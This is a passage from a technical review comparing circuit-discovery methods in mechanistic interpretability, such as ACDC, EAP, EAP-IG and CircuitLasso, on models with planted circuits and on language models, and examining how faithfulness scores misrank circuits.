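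They also tested two new methods based on graph neural networks, which process a graph by passing information between connected parts. Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) trains a network on 25 models with known circuits, then uses it to score the edges of other models. For each edge, the network receives the clean and corrupted signals and the gradients. The other method adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. It trains a small network to turn features of the model's weights into edge masks that aim to preserve the model's output. This training needs no known circuits, although the researchers used some to choose the method's settings.

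EAP-IG had the highest median edge AUROC, followed by PGExplainer (0.950) and GCL (0.946). ACDC and EAP were only slightly below GCL. EAP's result is the most surprising because it was far behind in 2024. The models and the treatment of the scores both differed from those in 2024. For each method, Tan and colleagues used a separate set of models to choose between raw and absolute scores, and between taking the top edges and selecting them greedily. We can't tell which of these changes helped EAP.

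The ranking of the methods also depended on how the curve was drawn. The main test measured the circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and joined the points with straight lines. On a graph with 262 edges, the smallest size allows less than one edge. When the curve instead used every distinct score as a cut-off for EAP, EAP-IG, PGExplainer and GCL, and all 16 settings for ACDC and subnetwork probing, ACDC had the highest median and PGExplainer fell below GCL. Both versions used the same models and planted circuits, so ACDC replaced EAP-IG in first place only because the scoring changed.

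Tan and colleagues prefer the fixed sizes because every method then gets the same ten tests. That is reasonable, but a few points can miss much of what happens at small sizes, which matter here because the median planted circuit contains only 5.7% of its model's edges.

A method can also have a high AUROC and still return many wrong edges. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to circuits no larger than the planted one, a median of 53% of the edges GCL returned were correct, and it found 46% of the planted edges. ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG did better on both measures, even though two of them had a lower median AUROC than GCL. This test is more relevant than AUROC for anyone who wants a circuit to study rather than a ranking of every edge.

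GCL's score is also not directly comparable to the others, because GCL learns from planted circuits and can exploit whatever they have in common. Removing the connections that let edges share information lowered its median AUROC only from 0.946 to 0.926, so most of its success came from the features of individual edges. Nobody has a large set of known language-model circuits to train it on.

### A method that never intervenes

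Yin and colleagues took a very different approach with CircuitLasso, which looks for edges without ablating anything or computing the model's gradients. It runs the model on clean and corrupted inputs, averages each component's activations over the tokens, and then tries to predict every component's activations from those of earlier components. The method minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where X holds the activations, A holds the weights used for prediction and λ sets the strength of a penalty on their total size. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the remaining ones indicate the edges. A can only contain links that run forward through the model.

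They tested CircuitLasso, EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main models and IOI, using structural Hamming distance instead of AUROC. This distance is the number of planted edges a circuit misses plus the number of wrong edges it includes. The table gives the averages. The last row, calculated from their edge counts, shows the score of a method that always returns an empty circuit.

| Method | Errors per model, 16 main models | Errors per model, including IOI | Average share of planted edges found | Seconds per model |
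|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.08 | 3.61 | 30% | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.19 | 2.98 | 49% | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 2.35 | 3.16 | 40% | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.06 | 2.84 | – | About 60 |
| Empty circuit | 3.31 | – | 0% | – |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the linear version of CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and takes a third of the running time. The error counts support this, with identical results on 11 of the 16 models and a difference of at most one edge on the others. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all 16, which agrees with the 2024 comparison. On IOI, however, the averages imply about 12 errors for EAP and about 16 for both EAP-IG and the linear version.

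EAP made only slightly fewer errors than a method that returns an empty circuit, and even EAP-IG missed about half of the planted edges. On case 13, which classifies the trend in a series of numbers, EAP, EAP-IG and linear CircuitLasso each missed all three planted edges and added two wrong ones. That makes five errors each, compared with three for an empty circuit.

Some of these errors look too regular to come from the methods themselves. In all nine circuits with two edges, EAP-IG missed exactly one edge and added none. Linear CircuitLasso did the same in seven of them, although it works on an entirely different principle. The cause may be the set-up, for example a type of edge that the methods could never return or a strict limit on circuit size. A distance based on one circuit per run depends heavily on the size limit the researcher chooses, whereas AUROC covers a range of sizes.

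CircuitLasso's success also doesn't show that observing a model is as good as intervening on it. Two components can vary together because a third one drives both, and a regression can mistake this for a direct connection. Most of the circuits have only two or three edges, so there are few chances for such mistakes. Mueller and colleagues also describe the tasks in InterpBench as relatively simple, because people designed the circuits by hand.

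The larger circuits in the newer models would be a harder test. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edge subnetwork probing on ten of those models, but it measures how well the discovered circuits reproduce the model's answers, not how many planted edges they contain.

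## What bias does each method's pattern of errors reveal?

A method can miss a planted edge because it estimates the edge's effect badly, or because the reference uses a criterion other than that effect to decide which edges belong, in which case the method can miss the edge even if it measures the effect correctly. A very small circuit with two routes to the same answer shows the difference.

### Two routes to one answer

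Suppose head A sends a signal a, head B sends a signal b, and the model's output is

output = min(1, a + b)

Both signals, and therefore the output, are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Either signal alone is enough to produce the full output, so each head is a backup for the other.

Suppose ACDC tests A's edge first. Replacing a with 0 leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so ACDC removes the edge. Replacing b as well lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps B's edge at any threshold τ up to 1. If ACDC tests B's edge first, it removes that edge and keeps A's. No positive threshold returns both edges, because removing the first one does not change the output.

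EAP multiplies the change in each signal, −1, by the slope of the output at the clean input. At that input, a + b is 2, well above the cap, so the slope is zero and both edges score zero. HISP also gives the two heads scores of zero.

EAP-IG with blended inputs moves both signals from 0 to 1 together. The output's slope with respect to each signal is 1 until both reach 0.5, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so each edge scores −0.5, and the two scores add up to the total drop of 1. (With five steps, only the points 0.2 and 0.4 lie on the slope, so each edge scores −0.4.) The version with blended activations holds b at 1 while varying a. The output doesn't change, so both edges score zero.

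The two versions of EAP-IG therefore give conflicting results for both edges, and papers don't always make clear which version they used. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) credits its EAP-IG to Hanna and colleagues, who blended inputs, but describes blending activations.

If edge subnetwork probing adds a penalty of λ for each edge it keeps, the total loss is 1 with no edges, λ with one edge and 2λ with both. For any λ between 0 and 1, keeping one edge minimizes the total loss, but the objective doesn't determine which one.

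| Method | Edges it finds | Question for which this is the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| HISP, EAP, EAP-IG with blended activations | Neither | Which edges does the output need while the rest of the model is intact? |
| ACDC | The one it tests last | What is the smallest circuit that preserves the output? |
| Edge subnetwork probing | Either one | What is the smallest circuit that preserves the output? |
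| EAP-IG with blended inputs | Both | Which edges contribute to the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs? |

EAP's score of zero is correct for the first question, since ablating one edge has no effect. EAP also gave A → B a score of zero in the earlier toy model, but that was an estimation error, because ablating the edge lowered the model's score by 6.

The result also depends on the direction of the test. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ablating signals in a clean run, which tests whether they are necessary, from restoring clean signals in a corrupted run, which tests whether they are sufficient. Restoring either a or b raises the output from 0 to 1, so the restoration test finds both edges. It fails when the output needs both signals, as in max(0, a + b − 1), because restoring only one leaves the output at 0, even though removing either one from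 the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Conmy and colleagues built the two-route case as a one-layer transformer with two heads. They tested it on a single prompt with zero ablation and counted both heads' edges as correct. ACDC found one head and HISP found neither. Node subnetwork probing found one, plus several extra nodes that the researchers couldn't fully explain. They wrote that the problem had many easy fixes, but that work on real language models should come first.

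This hand-built model therefore shows the bias directly. InterpBench hardly tests for it, because resampling most planted nodes in the 16 main models changes every answer, which couldn't happen if another node could fully replace them. Using a single prompt also made the test harder for ACDC. If some inputs had only a at 1 and others had only b at 1, removing either edge would make some answers wrong, and ACDC would keep both edges at a low enough threshold.

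### Flat gradients

Gupta and colleagues suggested that EAP and subnetwork probing may have done worse than ACDC because the InterpBench models have very small gradients, possibly as a result of training to 100%.

Their explanation fits the loss they used for EAP on classification tasks. The gradient of cross-entropy at the logit of answer j is

∂L/∂(logit j) = pⱼ − tⱼ

where pⱼ is the predicted probability and tⱼ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. A backward pass starts from these values and multiplies them by the slopes of earlier and earlier steps. If the model is almost certain of the right answer, the starting values are close to zero, and so are most gradients inside the model.

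On a task with two possible answers, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. At d = 10, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99995, and the slope of the loss is −0.000045. If ablating an edge changes d to −10, the loss rises by 10, but EAP predicts a rise of −20 × −0.000045 = 0.0009.

Averaging over a path helps because the model's answer is uncertain along part of it. If five blended inputs give d values of −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10, the average slope is −0.4 and the predicted rise is 8.

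However, small gradients don't necessarily spoil a ranking. In this example, the same factor of 0.000045 multiplies every edge's score, so the order of the edges doesn't change, and AUROC depends only on that order. The ranking changes if the factor varies between examples. An input on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a factor of 0.1, about 2,200 times larger, so it would dominate the average. Flat spots inside the network can also shrink some edges' scores more than others.

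Small gradients should affect subnetwork probing less. With KL divergence as its loss, the gradient at each logit is the circuit's probability minus the full model's. This difference is close to zero while the circuit still behaves like the full model. But the size penalty keeps lowering the masks until the two outputs differ, and then the gradient grows. Edge subnetwork probing also nearly matched ACDC on the same models, so small gradients are unlikely to be the main reason the node version did worse.

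EAP has a different problem on the two regression tasks. However accurate the model is, the slope of the absolute error is 1 when the answer is too high and −1 when it is too low, so an edge's estimated effects can cancel when EAP averages them over inputs.

InterpBench therefore suggests that flat gradients hurt EAP, but the training that planted the circuits may also have created the flatness. Nobody has shown that training to 100% accuracy was the cause. A model can get every answer right without assigning the correct answers probabilities near 1, although further training with cross-entropy tends to raise those probabilities. Tan and colleagues also found that EAP performed only slightly worse than ACDC on a different selection of mostly InterpBench models, so this kind of training doesn't always make EAP perform badly. Rerunning EAP with the logit difference as its metric would be a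 useful check, because that metric's gradient with respect to the two logits is always 1 and −1.

### Flat gradients in language models

The clearest evidence that flat gradients hide important components comes from ordinary language models. Kramár and colleagues studied attribution patching, which applies EAP's estimate to nodes, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the estimates with the effects of ablating the same nodes, so the mismatches can't come from a faulty reference circuit.

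Many of the nodes that the estimate missed were queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. When one position gets nearly all the attention weight, small changes in the scores barely change the weights. If a position's attention score falls from 8 to −8 relative to its only competitor, its weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003. Extrapolating from the slope at 8 gives a fall of only 0.005.

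To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recomputed the attention weights with the corrupted query or key and used gradients only for the rest of the network. This removed many of the misses and takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys combined. InterpBench's scoring would partly hide this kind of error because it merges a head's three inputs.

They also found a second cause of misses, which doesn't require a flat gradient. A node's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later nodes can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total shrinks to 0.025. To reduce such misses, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute results, which requires one backward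 pass per layer. This helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network, rather than at the component itself. For a change δ in a component's signal, they estimate the effect as

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output metric, which measures how the gradient itself changes. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with only the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

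This fits the usual account, repeated in *Beyond Patching* (2026), that EAP underestimates an edge when the loss is flat at the clean input. In the cross-entropy example, the flat part is in the loss itself, which is computed after every component.

The table shows Zhang and Wang's errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
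|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, factual questions | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The single correction works only if the curvature at the clean input is informative about the rest of the path. In the two-route example, the second derivative at the clean input is also zero, so the correction changes nothing. In the cross-entropy example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.0009 to 0.01, but the true effect is 10.

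The last two rows are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang's integrated gradients change one component at a time, so with enough steps the result should converge to the true effect. But on Pythia-410M's IOI task, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about forty, which curvature can't easily explain. The gradient and ablation runs may have differed in some other way, in which case part of the measured error comes from the comparison and not from attribution patching.

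These errors changed the membership of GPT-2's IOI circuit very little, since attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects. But they can still matter for a circuit. One head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces EAP-IG's straight path because that path also passes through flat regions. But flat regions don't always cause errors. In the two-route example, half of the path is flat because the output doesn't change there, and EAP-IG with many steps still divides the total effect correctly. The problem is greater with few steps, because they may all miss the part where the output changes.

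### The order in which ACDC tests edges

In the two-route example, the order of the tests decides which edge ACDC keeps. Order can matter even when no edge is a backup for another. Suppose three identical edges each add 1 to an output of 3, and the metric is the squared distance from the full model's output. Removing one edge raises the distance from 0 to 1, and removing a second raises it from 1 to 4, an increase of 3. With τ = 2, ACDC therefore removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other two.

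KL divergence behaves much like a squared distance when the two distributions are close, so early removals usually increase it the least. This makes ACDC more likely to keep the edges it tests late.

The practical evidence that head order affects ACDC's results is one remark in an appendix. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer, using text where the model can predict a word by finding an earlier occurrence of the same phrase. They got better results when they tried the heads within each layer in increasing numerical order, the reverse of their usual order. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so an order that works well on one model doesn't indicate which order will work well on another.

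Compiled models can't show much of this bias, because edges outside the circuit have exactly zero effect regardless of the order in which they are tested. The trained InterpBench models are a better test, especially case 8, where nodes outside the circuit matter only when ablated together. Running ACDC on that model with several random edge orders would show how much of the circuit it finds depends on the order.

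### Components that work against the answer

Some components make a model worse at its task. For example, the IOI circuit includes two "negative" heads that lower the logit of the correct name. Whether ACDC keeps them depends on the metric it uses.

Suppose the other heads contribute 5 to the logit difference and a negative head contributes −1, for a total of 4. If ACDC tries to maximise the logit difference, it removes an edge when

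(score before removal) − (score after removal) < τ

For the negative head, this is 4 − 5 = −1, which is below every positive threshold, so ACDC always removes it. Subnetwork probing has the same bias with this metric, because masking the head improves the score and shrinks the circuit.

Measuring the distance from the full model only partly solves the problem. Removing the negative head from the full model changes the score from 4 to 5, so ACDC keeps the head if τ is at most 1. But if ACDC has already removed some helpful edges and the circuit's score has fallen to 3, removing the head brings the score back to 4. This reduces the distance, so ACDC removes the head, and the circuit is then missing both the helpful edges and the negative head. KL divergence compares whole distributions, so the two omissions rarely cancel this exactly, but a partial cancellation can still lead ACDC to remove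 the head.

The IOI results fit this account. With KL divergence and τ = 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all in the published circuit, but missed both negative heads. It found both at τ = 0.00398, but the resulting 443-edge circuit also included several heads outside the published one. (The first run treated each head as a single node and the second split each head into its three inputs, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable.) With logit difference as the metric, ACDC didn't recover the negative heads at any threshold.

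EAP avoids this bias by ranking edges by absolute score. *EAP-GP* suggests that this kind of ranking may let in edges that harm performance, which could explain why its circuits did worse when the method used more than five steps.

Planted models give almost no evidence about this bias. Their programs don't need a step that lowers the score of the right answer, and strict training penalises any unassigned component that changes the answer. A method could therefore do very well on InterpBench and still miss every negative component in a language model. Planting a program with a suppressing step would test whether a method can find such components.

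### From nodes to edges

For node subnetwork probing and HISP, researchers fill in the edges between nodes. Miller and colleagues point out that this causes errors because two important nodes can have an unimportant edge between them. When that happens, no choice of node scores can rank the edges correctly.

The number of extra edges grows quickly. If k components form a chain from input to output, and each uses only the signal from the one before it, the true circuit has k + 1 edges, but a perfect node mask returns (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. The mask returns six edges instead of three for a chain of two components, and 66 instead of 11 for a chain of ten.

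Three extra edges needn't lower AUROC by much in a large graph. With 262 edges, the median in Tan and colleagues' test, they give a false positive rate of about 1.2%, so the AUROC can fall by only about 0.01. But the effect size that Gupta and colleagues report doesn't depend on how far apart two scores are, so if most of ACDC's scores are close to 1, a consistent loss of 0.01 could produce a large effect size against node subnetwork probing.

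This error is clear in compiled models, where node subnetwork probing found all the right nodes under zero ablation but did worse on edges. The gap was much smaller on IOI, with an AUROC of 0.842 for nodes and 0.823 for edges, probably because the IOI reference was also built by filling in edges.

### Circuits that aren't there

A search through enough subgraphs may find one that fits the task by accident. Conmy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks with random weights can contain subnetworks that perform well without training. To test for this, they removed a trained model's behaviour and checked whether the methods could still find a circuit for it.

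They made these "reset networks" by shuffling the numbers within each head's query, key and value matrices, along with the biases of the MLP layers. This disrupts what the model computes but preserves many statistics of its activations, such as their average size in each layer. They ran ACDC, HISP and node subnetwork probing on the reset networks and measured how closely the resulting circuits matched the original model's predictions. A method whose circuits matched closely would be fitting those predictions rather than finding a mechanism.

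All three methods matched the original model much better when they searched the trained network than when they searched the reset one, so their results depended on what the network had learned. But with zero ablation, HISP and subnetwork probing also found circuits in the reset network that reduced the KL divergence. Subnetwork probing did this to some extent with resample ablation too. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

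Subnetwork probing can do this by adjusting all its masks together to reduce the divergence. HISP never optimises the circuit's output directly, so something else must explain its result.

Ablation may simply have made the reset network less confident. Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reset network gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The KL divergence is 3.8. If ablation removes enough of the scrambled signals to make the two tokens equally likely, the divergence falls to 0.37, even though the circuit's output carries no information about the task. The shuffling also seems to leave the token embeddings and output weights unchanged, so a circuit could still use what the model had learned about which words tend to follow each other.

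A lower divergence on a reset network is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a method has reported a mechanism that doesn't exist. A stricter test would compare each circuit with the best prediction that ignores the input. Repeating the test on shuffled InterpBench models would also help, because many of their tasks have a definite right answer for every input, and a circuit that was only less confident would still get most answers wrong.

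## Can a faithfulness score tell the planted circuit from its rivals?

Most language model tasks have no reference circuit, so researchers choose between candidates by faithfulness. They run several methods, or one method with several settings, and keep the circuit that best preserves the model's output. This works only if the circuit the model uses scores higher than other circuits of the same size. Researchers can check this on models with planted circuits.

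### How many circuits do the same job?

In the two-route example, two equally small circuits each preserved the output perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied how common such ties are by listing the candidate explanations of very small networks.

Their main example is a multilayer perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits. The researchers ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that got every answer right. Requiring perfect accuracy therefore ruled out nearly all the candidates but did not identify a single circuit.

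They then asked what each of the 85 circuits computes. They assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit, and required that the gate's value could be read off the unit's activation. Each circuit had 535.8 valid assignments on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for parts of the network that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithm did. IIT trains networks to meet this same criterion. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

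As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

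Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The researchers had expected this, since a network with more tasks has fewer units available for each. An InterpBench model has only one task, so it may allow more rival explanations than a language model's components do.

The 85 circuits needn't be 85 ways of computing XOR, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single idle connection. Deleting the rest of the network also amounts to zero ablation, and accuracy depends only on the answer, not on the rest of the output. But choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because sparsity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that also requires justifying what an explanation leaves out. SIIT's strictness penalty enforces something close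 to this, so an SIIT model should have fewer rivals to its planted circuit than a network trained only for accuracy, although the model is much too large for anyone to list them all.

### Different edges, same answers

Language models have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC 75 times on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should predict D. Only the words varied, with some runs using rare words and others common ones. Each condition had three runs, each on a fresh sample.

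The resulting circuits overlapped only partly. The average overlap, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them, ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.79 in the smallest. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs of the same condition. Yet the circuits worked almost equally well on data from other runs of the same condition, where their average accuracy was 0.990 to 1.017 times their accuracy on their own data.

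To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word at the start of the prompt meant "copy from the prompt", and another meant "answer from a memorised table". In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

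ACDC seems to choose among interchangeable edges, and small changes in the data seem to change which ones it picks. Two circuits can give the same answers through different mechanisms, so matching answers don't prove that they share one. But swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word prompts supports this interpretation of ACDC. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time.

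The paper also compared two rules for running a circuit. The stricter rule keeps only the selected edges, while the looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all conditions, the looser rule raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Researchers face the same choice with planted circuits.

### Tests that a circuit can fail

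A circuit can also face tests that don't involve choosing a winner. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three for an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** with the circuit knocked out, the performance of the remaining network is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
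- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges, and repeat this at least 1,000 times.

The two compiled circuits from the ACDC paper passed all three tests. Of the four circuits from trained models, the one for induction, which continues a repeated phrase, passed the independence and minimality tests. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did the circuit for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. The main results list the Docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix contradicts this and reports that fewer than half of its edges are distinguishable from irrelevant ones.

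Two of the three passes for the compiled circuits are little evidence of faithfulness. The equivalence test counts the inputs on which the circuit does better than the model, which should be about half. A perfect copy never does better, so it would fail. Shi and colleagues recognised that the test didn't apply and counted these circuits as equivalent by design. The independence test measures performance as the distance from the right answer. If a compiled model is always right, that distance is the same on every input, so it can't depend on anything and any circuit would pass. Only the minimality test was a real test, and it showed that every edge of both compiled circuits mattered.

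Redundancy can also make the three tests impossible to pass together, even when we know exactly how the model works. In the two-route example, a circuit with one route fails independence because the other route still gives the answer after the first is knocked out. A circuit with both routes fails minimality because removing either one changes nothing.

Shi and colleagues offer two less strict tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness was not due to chance. But neither circuit was minimal, because the researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's without losing faithfulness.

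The other comparison measured the damage from knocking a circuit out. Knocking out the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacements were signals from corrupted inputs, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that knock-out damage can't establish a circuit's quality on its own.

### Ranking circuits of equal size

These tests can expose a bad circuit but don't determine which of two candidates to keep. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines that choice using ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym prediction. It always compares two circuits of exactly the same size, so neither has the advantage of keeping more of the model.

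The researchers take two measurements of each circuit, on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first is its faithfulness, based on the KL divergence from the full model under resample, mean or zero ablation. The second is its agreement with the full model, which is the share of answers on which the two have the same top choice, except on Greater-Than, where it is the share of correct answers. They measure agreement under resample ablation, whichever ablation they use for faithfulness. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness has the lower agreement.

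InterpBench plants nodes, but the comparison uses edges, so the researchers had to convert the planted circuits. They kept every outgoing edge of each planted node, which is the looser rule from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. For task 113, this turned 30 edges into 587. A rival the same size as a converted circuit therefore has far more edges than the program's graph. The researchers checked that the converted circuits gave the same outputs as the node versions, then chose the ten largest from the classification tasks.

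In the first experiment, the researchers altered each reference circuit directly instead of using a discovery method. They replaced some of its edges with the same number from outside the circuit (for acronyms, they swapped heads). The amount replaced ranged from a single edge to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions for each amount. The table pools their counts over tasks.

| Misranked pairs, edited circuits | Resample | Mean | Zero |
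|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, two edited circuits | 5.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| Language models, reference against edited | 4.9% | 16.5% | 25.1% |
| InterpBench, two edited circuits | 3.1% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| InterpBench, reference against edited | 2.8% | 4.7% | 30.5% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Greater-Than, the misranking rate for pairs of edited circuits was 4.4% with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. On IOI, mean ablation misranked the reference against an edited circuit in 33.9% of cases and zero ablation in only 3.9%, although zero ablation usually has the higher rate.

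The worst errors occurred under zero ablation. On task 93, all 30 circuits that had lost 75% of their planted edges scored higher on faithfulness than the planted circuit. Those circuits agreed with the model on 11% of answers on average, while the planted circuit agreed on 99.9%.

As in the tests on reset networks, KL divergence may have given better scores to circuits with low-confidence outputs. Zero ablation could make a good circuit confidently wrong while a ruined circuit's outputs stay low in confidence.

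### Choosing among discovered circuits

In the second experiment, the researchers ran real discovery methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge subnetwork probing) 30 times on each task, with 100 prompts per run. Each time, they extracted a circuit the same size as the reference. After removing duplicates, they compared circuits found by the same method with each other and with the reference.

| Suite | Method | Two discovered circuits: resample | Mean | Zero | Reference against discovered: resample | Mean | Zero |
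|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 5.6% | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| Language models | EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 42.4% | 56.5% | 28.3% |
| Language models | ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 11.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Language models | Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 15.0% | 46.7% | 15.8% |
| InterpBench | EAP | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% | 7.4% | 11.8% | 47.8% |
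| InterpBench | EAP-IG | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 44.7% |
| InterpBench | ACDC | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% | 10.8% | 17.9% | 40.0% |
| InterpBench | Edge subnetwork probing | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 42.3% |

These rates depend heavily on how similar the circuits are. EAP-IG's rate on InterpBench is only 2.5% because nearly all of its circuits there agree with the model on every answer, and tied circuits can't be misranked. On the language-model tasks, its circuits are close in quality but not tied, and its rate is the highest of the four. These errors are small, however, since the circuit that scored better on faithfulness had only 1.1 points less agreement on average.

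Many of the errors under resample ablation are about this small. Each of the 100 prompts has three sets of replacement signals, so with one answer per prompt, a single answer is worth 0.33 points. The median loss was also 0.33 points when resampling misranked a language-model reference against an edited circuit. Among discovered InterpBench circuits, the median loss under resampling was 0.11 points, or three answers in 2,700, and only two of 1,310 misranked pairs lost five points or more. Differences this small could easily change with another 100 prompts. Counting how often agreement on the two sets of prompts ranks a pair of circuits differently would show how much of the error rate is sampling noise.

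Noise can't explain all the misrankings. Among pairs of edited InterpBench circuits, resampling produced 1,138 misrankings with a loss of at least five points, about a quarter of the total. Replacing KL divergence with another score doesn't solve the problem either. For discovered language-model circuits under resampling, the error rate fell only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.4% with differences in logits and 17.6% with differences in probabilities. On InterpBench, switching to differences in logits raised the error rate from 8.7% to 21.7%.

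### Task 97

The largest gap between methods occurred on task 97. EAP's circuits agreed with the model on 25.8% of answers on average, against 97.2% for ACDC, almost 100% for edge subnetwork probing and 100% for EAP-IG. For comparison, randomly replacing 20% of the planted circuit's edges gave 29.1% agreement, and replacing half gave 15.9%.

The set-up may have contributed to EAP's result. On InterpBench, the researchers used KL divergence as the objective for both gradient methods, although it normally gives EAP a gradient of zero. Rounding errors or a gradient taken elsewhere may still have produced a useful ranking, since EAP's circuits reached at least 95% agreement on eight of the other nine tasks. But the comparison with EAP-IG probably isn't fair.

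This gap is also not a failure of the faithfulness score, which never misranked an EAP circuit against the planted one on task 97, under any ablation. The experiment compares discovered circuits only within a method, so its error rates don't measure how often the score would rank the wrong method's circuit higher. For circuits as far apart as EAP's and EAP-IG's on this task, the ranking would probably be correct.

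### The restoration test

The researchers blame the misrankings on what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the signals that reach the circuit's own components. One circuit may tolerate this change better than another and score higher on faithfulness for that reason.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of equal-sized circuits from the second experiment. Each pair was misranked on both sets of prompts and differed by at least half a point of agreement. Half came from each suite, with 50 errors under resample ablation and 25 each under mean and zero ablation. For each pair, the researchers put back some of the signals that ablation had replaced:

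1. They grouped the edges missing from either circuit by the node that receives them.
2. They chose a random set of these groups and gave both circuits the full model's original signals on those edges, wherever the circuit had left them out.
3. They recomputed faithfulness and checked whether the circuit with more agreement now came first.
4. They tried ten sets at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%, and drew the smaller sets from a larger one that had worked where possible.
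5. They counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on the second set of prompts.

At least one set reversed the error in 96 of the 100 cases. The success rate was similar in language models (49 of 50) and InterpBench (47 of 50), and under resampling (49 of 50), mean ablation (23 of 25) and zero ablation (24 of 25). In 60 cases, a set at the 5% level was enough. Such a set typically restored the inputs of one node, about 17 edges.

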